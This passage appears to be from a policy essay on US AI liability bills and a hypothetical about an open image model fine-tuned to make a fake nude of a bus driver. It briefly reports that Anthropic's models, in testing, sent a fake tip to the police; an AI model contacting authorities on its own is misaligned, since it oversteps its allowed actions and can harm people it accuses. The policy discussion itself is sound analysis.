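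Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close that gap. Announcing the bill, Hawley described liability for "reckless" design and deployment, according to Roll Call. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives a fuller account, in which developers could be liable for less than recklessness. They would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and they failed to take reasonable precautions. That is close to negligence, which is an unusually low standard for a crime. Operators would be liable only if they knew that their agent would act recklessly.

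Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. This kind of strict liability is easier to defend for an agent's actions than for a model's answers, because making an agent ask before it acts doesn't keep information from the public, though it may make the agent less useful.

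Outputs and actions can overlap. In testing, Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to the police. If such a tip accused a real person, it would be a false statement, and sending it would be an action with its own consequences. A court could apply defamation law to the accusation and separately ask whether the developer should have let the agent contact the police.

Hawley has taken a different approach to what chatbots write to children. His GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots encourage minors to harm themselves. A Senate committee passed it unanimously in April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

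### A non-profit's image model

Suppose a four-person American non-profit trains an image model for illustrators. It removes sexual images from the training data and finds in testing that fine-tuning can restore the model's ability to make them, but only with some effort. It publishes the weights for free, under a licence that forbids sexual images of real people. A stranger fine-tunes the model on pornography and uploads the new version. Somebody else uses it to make a fake nude of a bus driver, and her colleagues see the picture. She can't identify the person who fine-tuned the model or the person who made the picture, so she sues the non-profit, which has $200,000.

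Under broad immunity, the claimant would get nothing, and the filter would make no legal difference, because a developer without one would be equally protected. Under strict liability, she could collect at most $200,000, and the non-profit would probably close. Making only deployers liable would put the blame on the right people, but she can't find them.

A duty to correct after notice would achieve little if it applied only to the non-profit, which could ask the site hosting the modified version to remove it but could do nothing about copies already downloaded. A duty on the site would help more. Compulsory insurance would pay her only if the non-profit was liable, and the premium might have stopped the release.

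A negligence rule should favour the non-profit, but that depends on what the court compares its model with. Ball predicts that any liability regime would amount to strict liability for open weights, because a developer can always protect a hosted model better. He would be right if courts treated hosting as the reasonable alternative. If they compared the model with other open releases, the non-profit would look careful, because none of the ten popular video models that Kamachee and colleagues examined came with a report of a similar fine-tuning test.

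A safe harbour would protect the non-profit more reliably if it required only precautions that a developer can take before release. If it also required logs and continuous monitoring, no open-weight developer could qualify. Ball would allow separate standards for open models, but the non-profit might be too small to afford the yearly audit.

The non-profit could fare worse under the AI LEAD Act than under ordinary negligence law. The driver could claim for both distress and damage to her reputation, although she would have to show that the model was already defective at release. The non-profit would escape strict liability if a substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm. But a change does not count as a substantial modification if the developer authorised it or could reasonably have anticipated it. The licence shows that the non-profit did not authorise this change, but the fine-tuning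 test suggests that the non-profit anticipated it. Her lawyer could therefore use the test as evidence against the non-profit, even though running it was a responsible precaution. Congress could fix this by extending the defence to developers that foresee a harmful modification and take reasonable steps to make it difficult.
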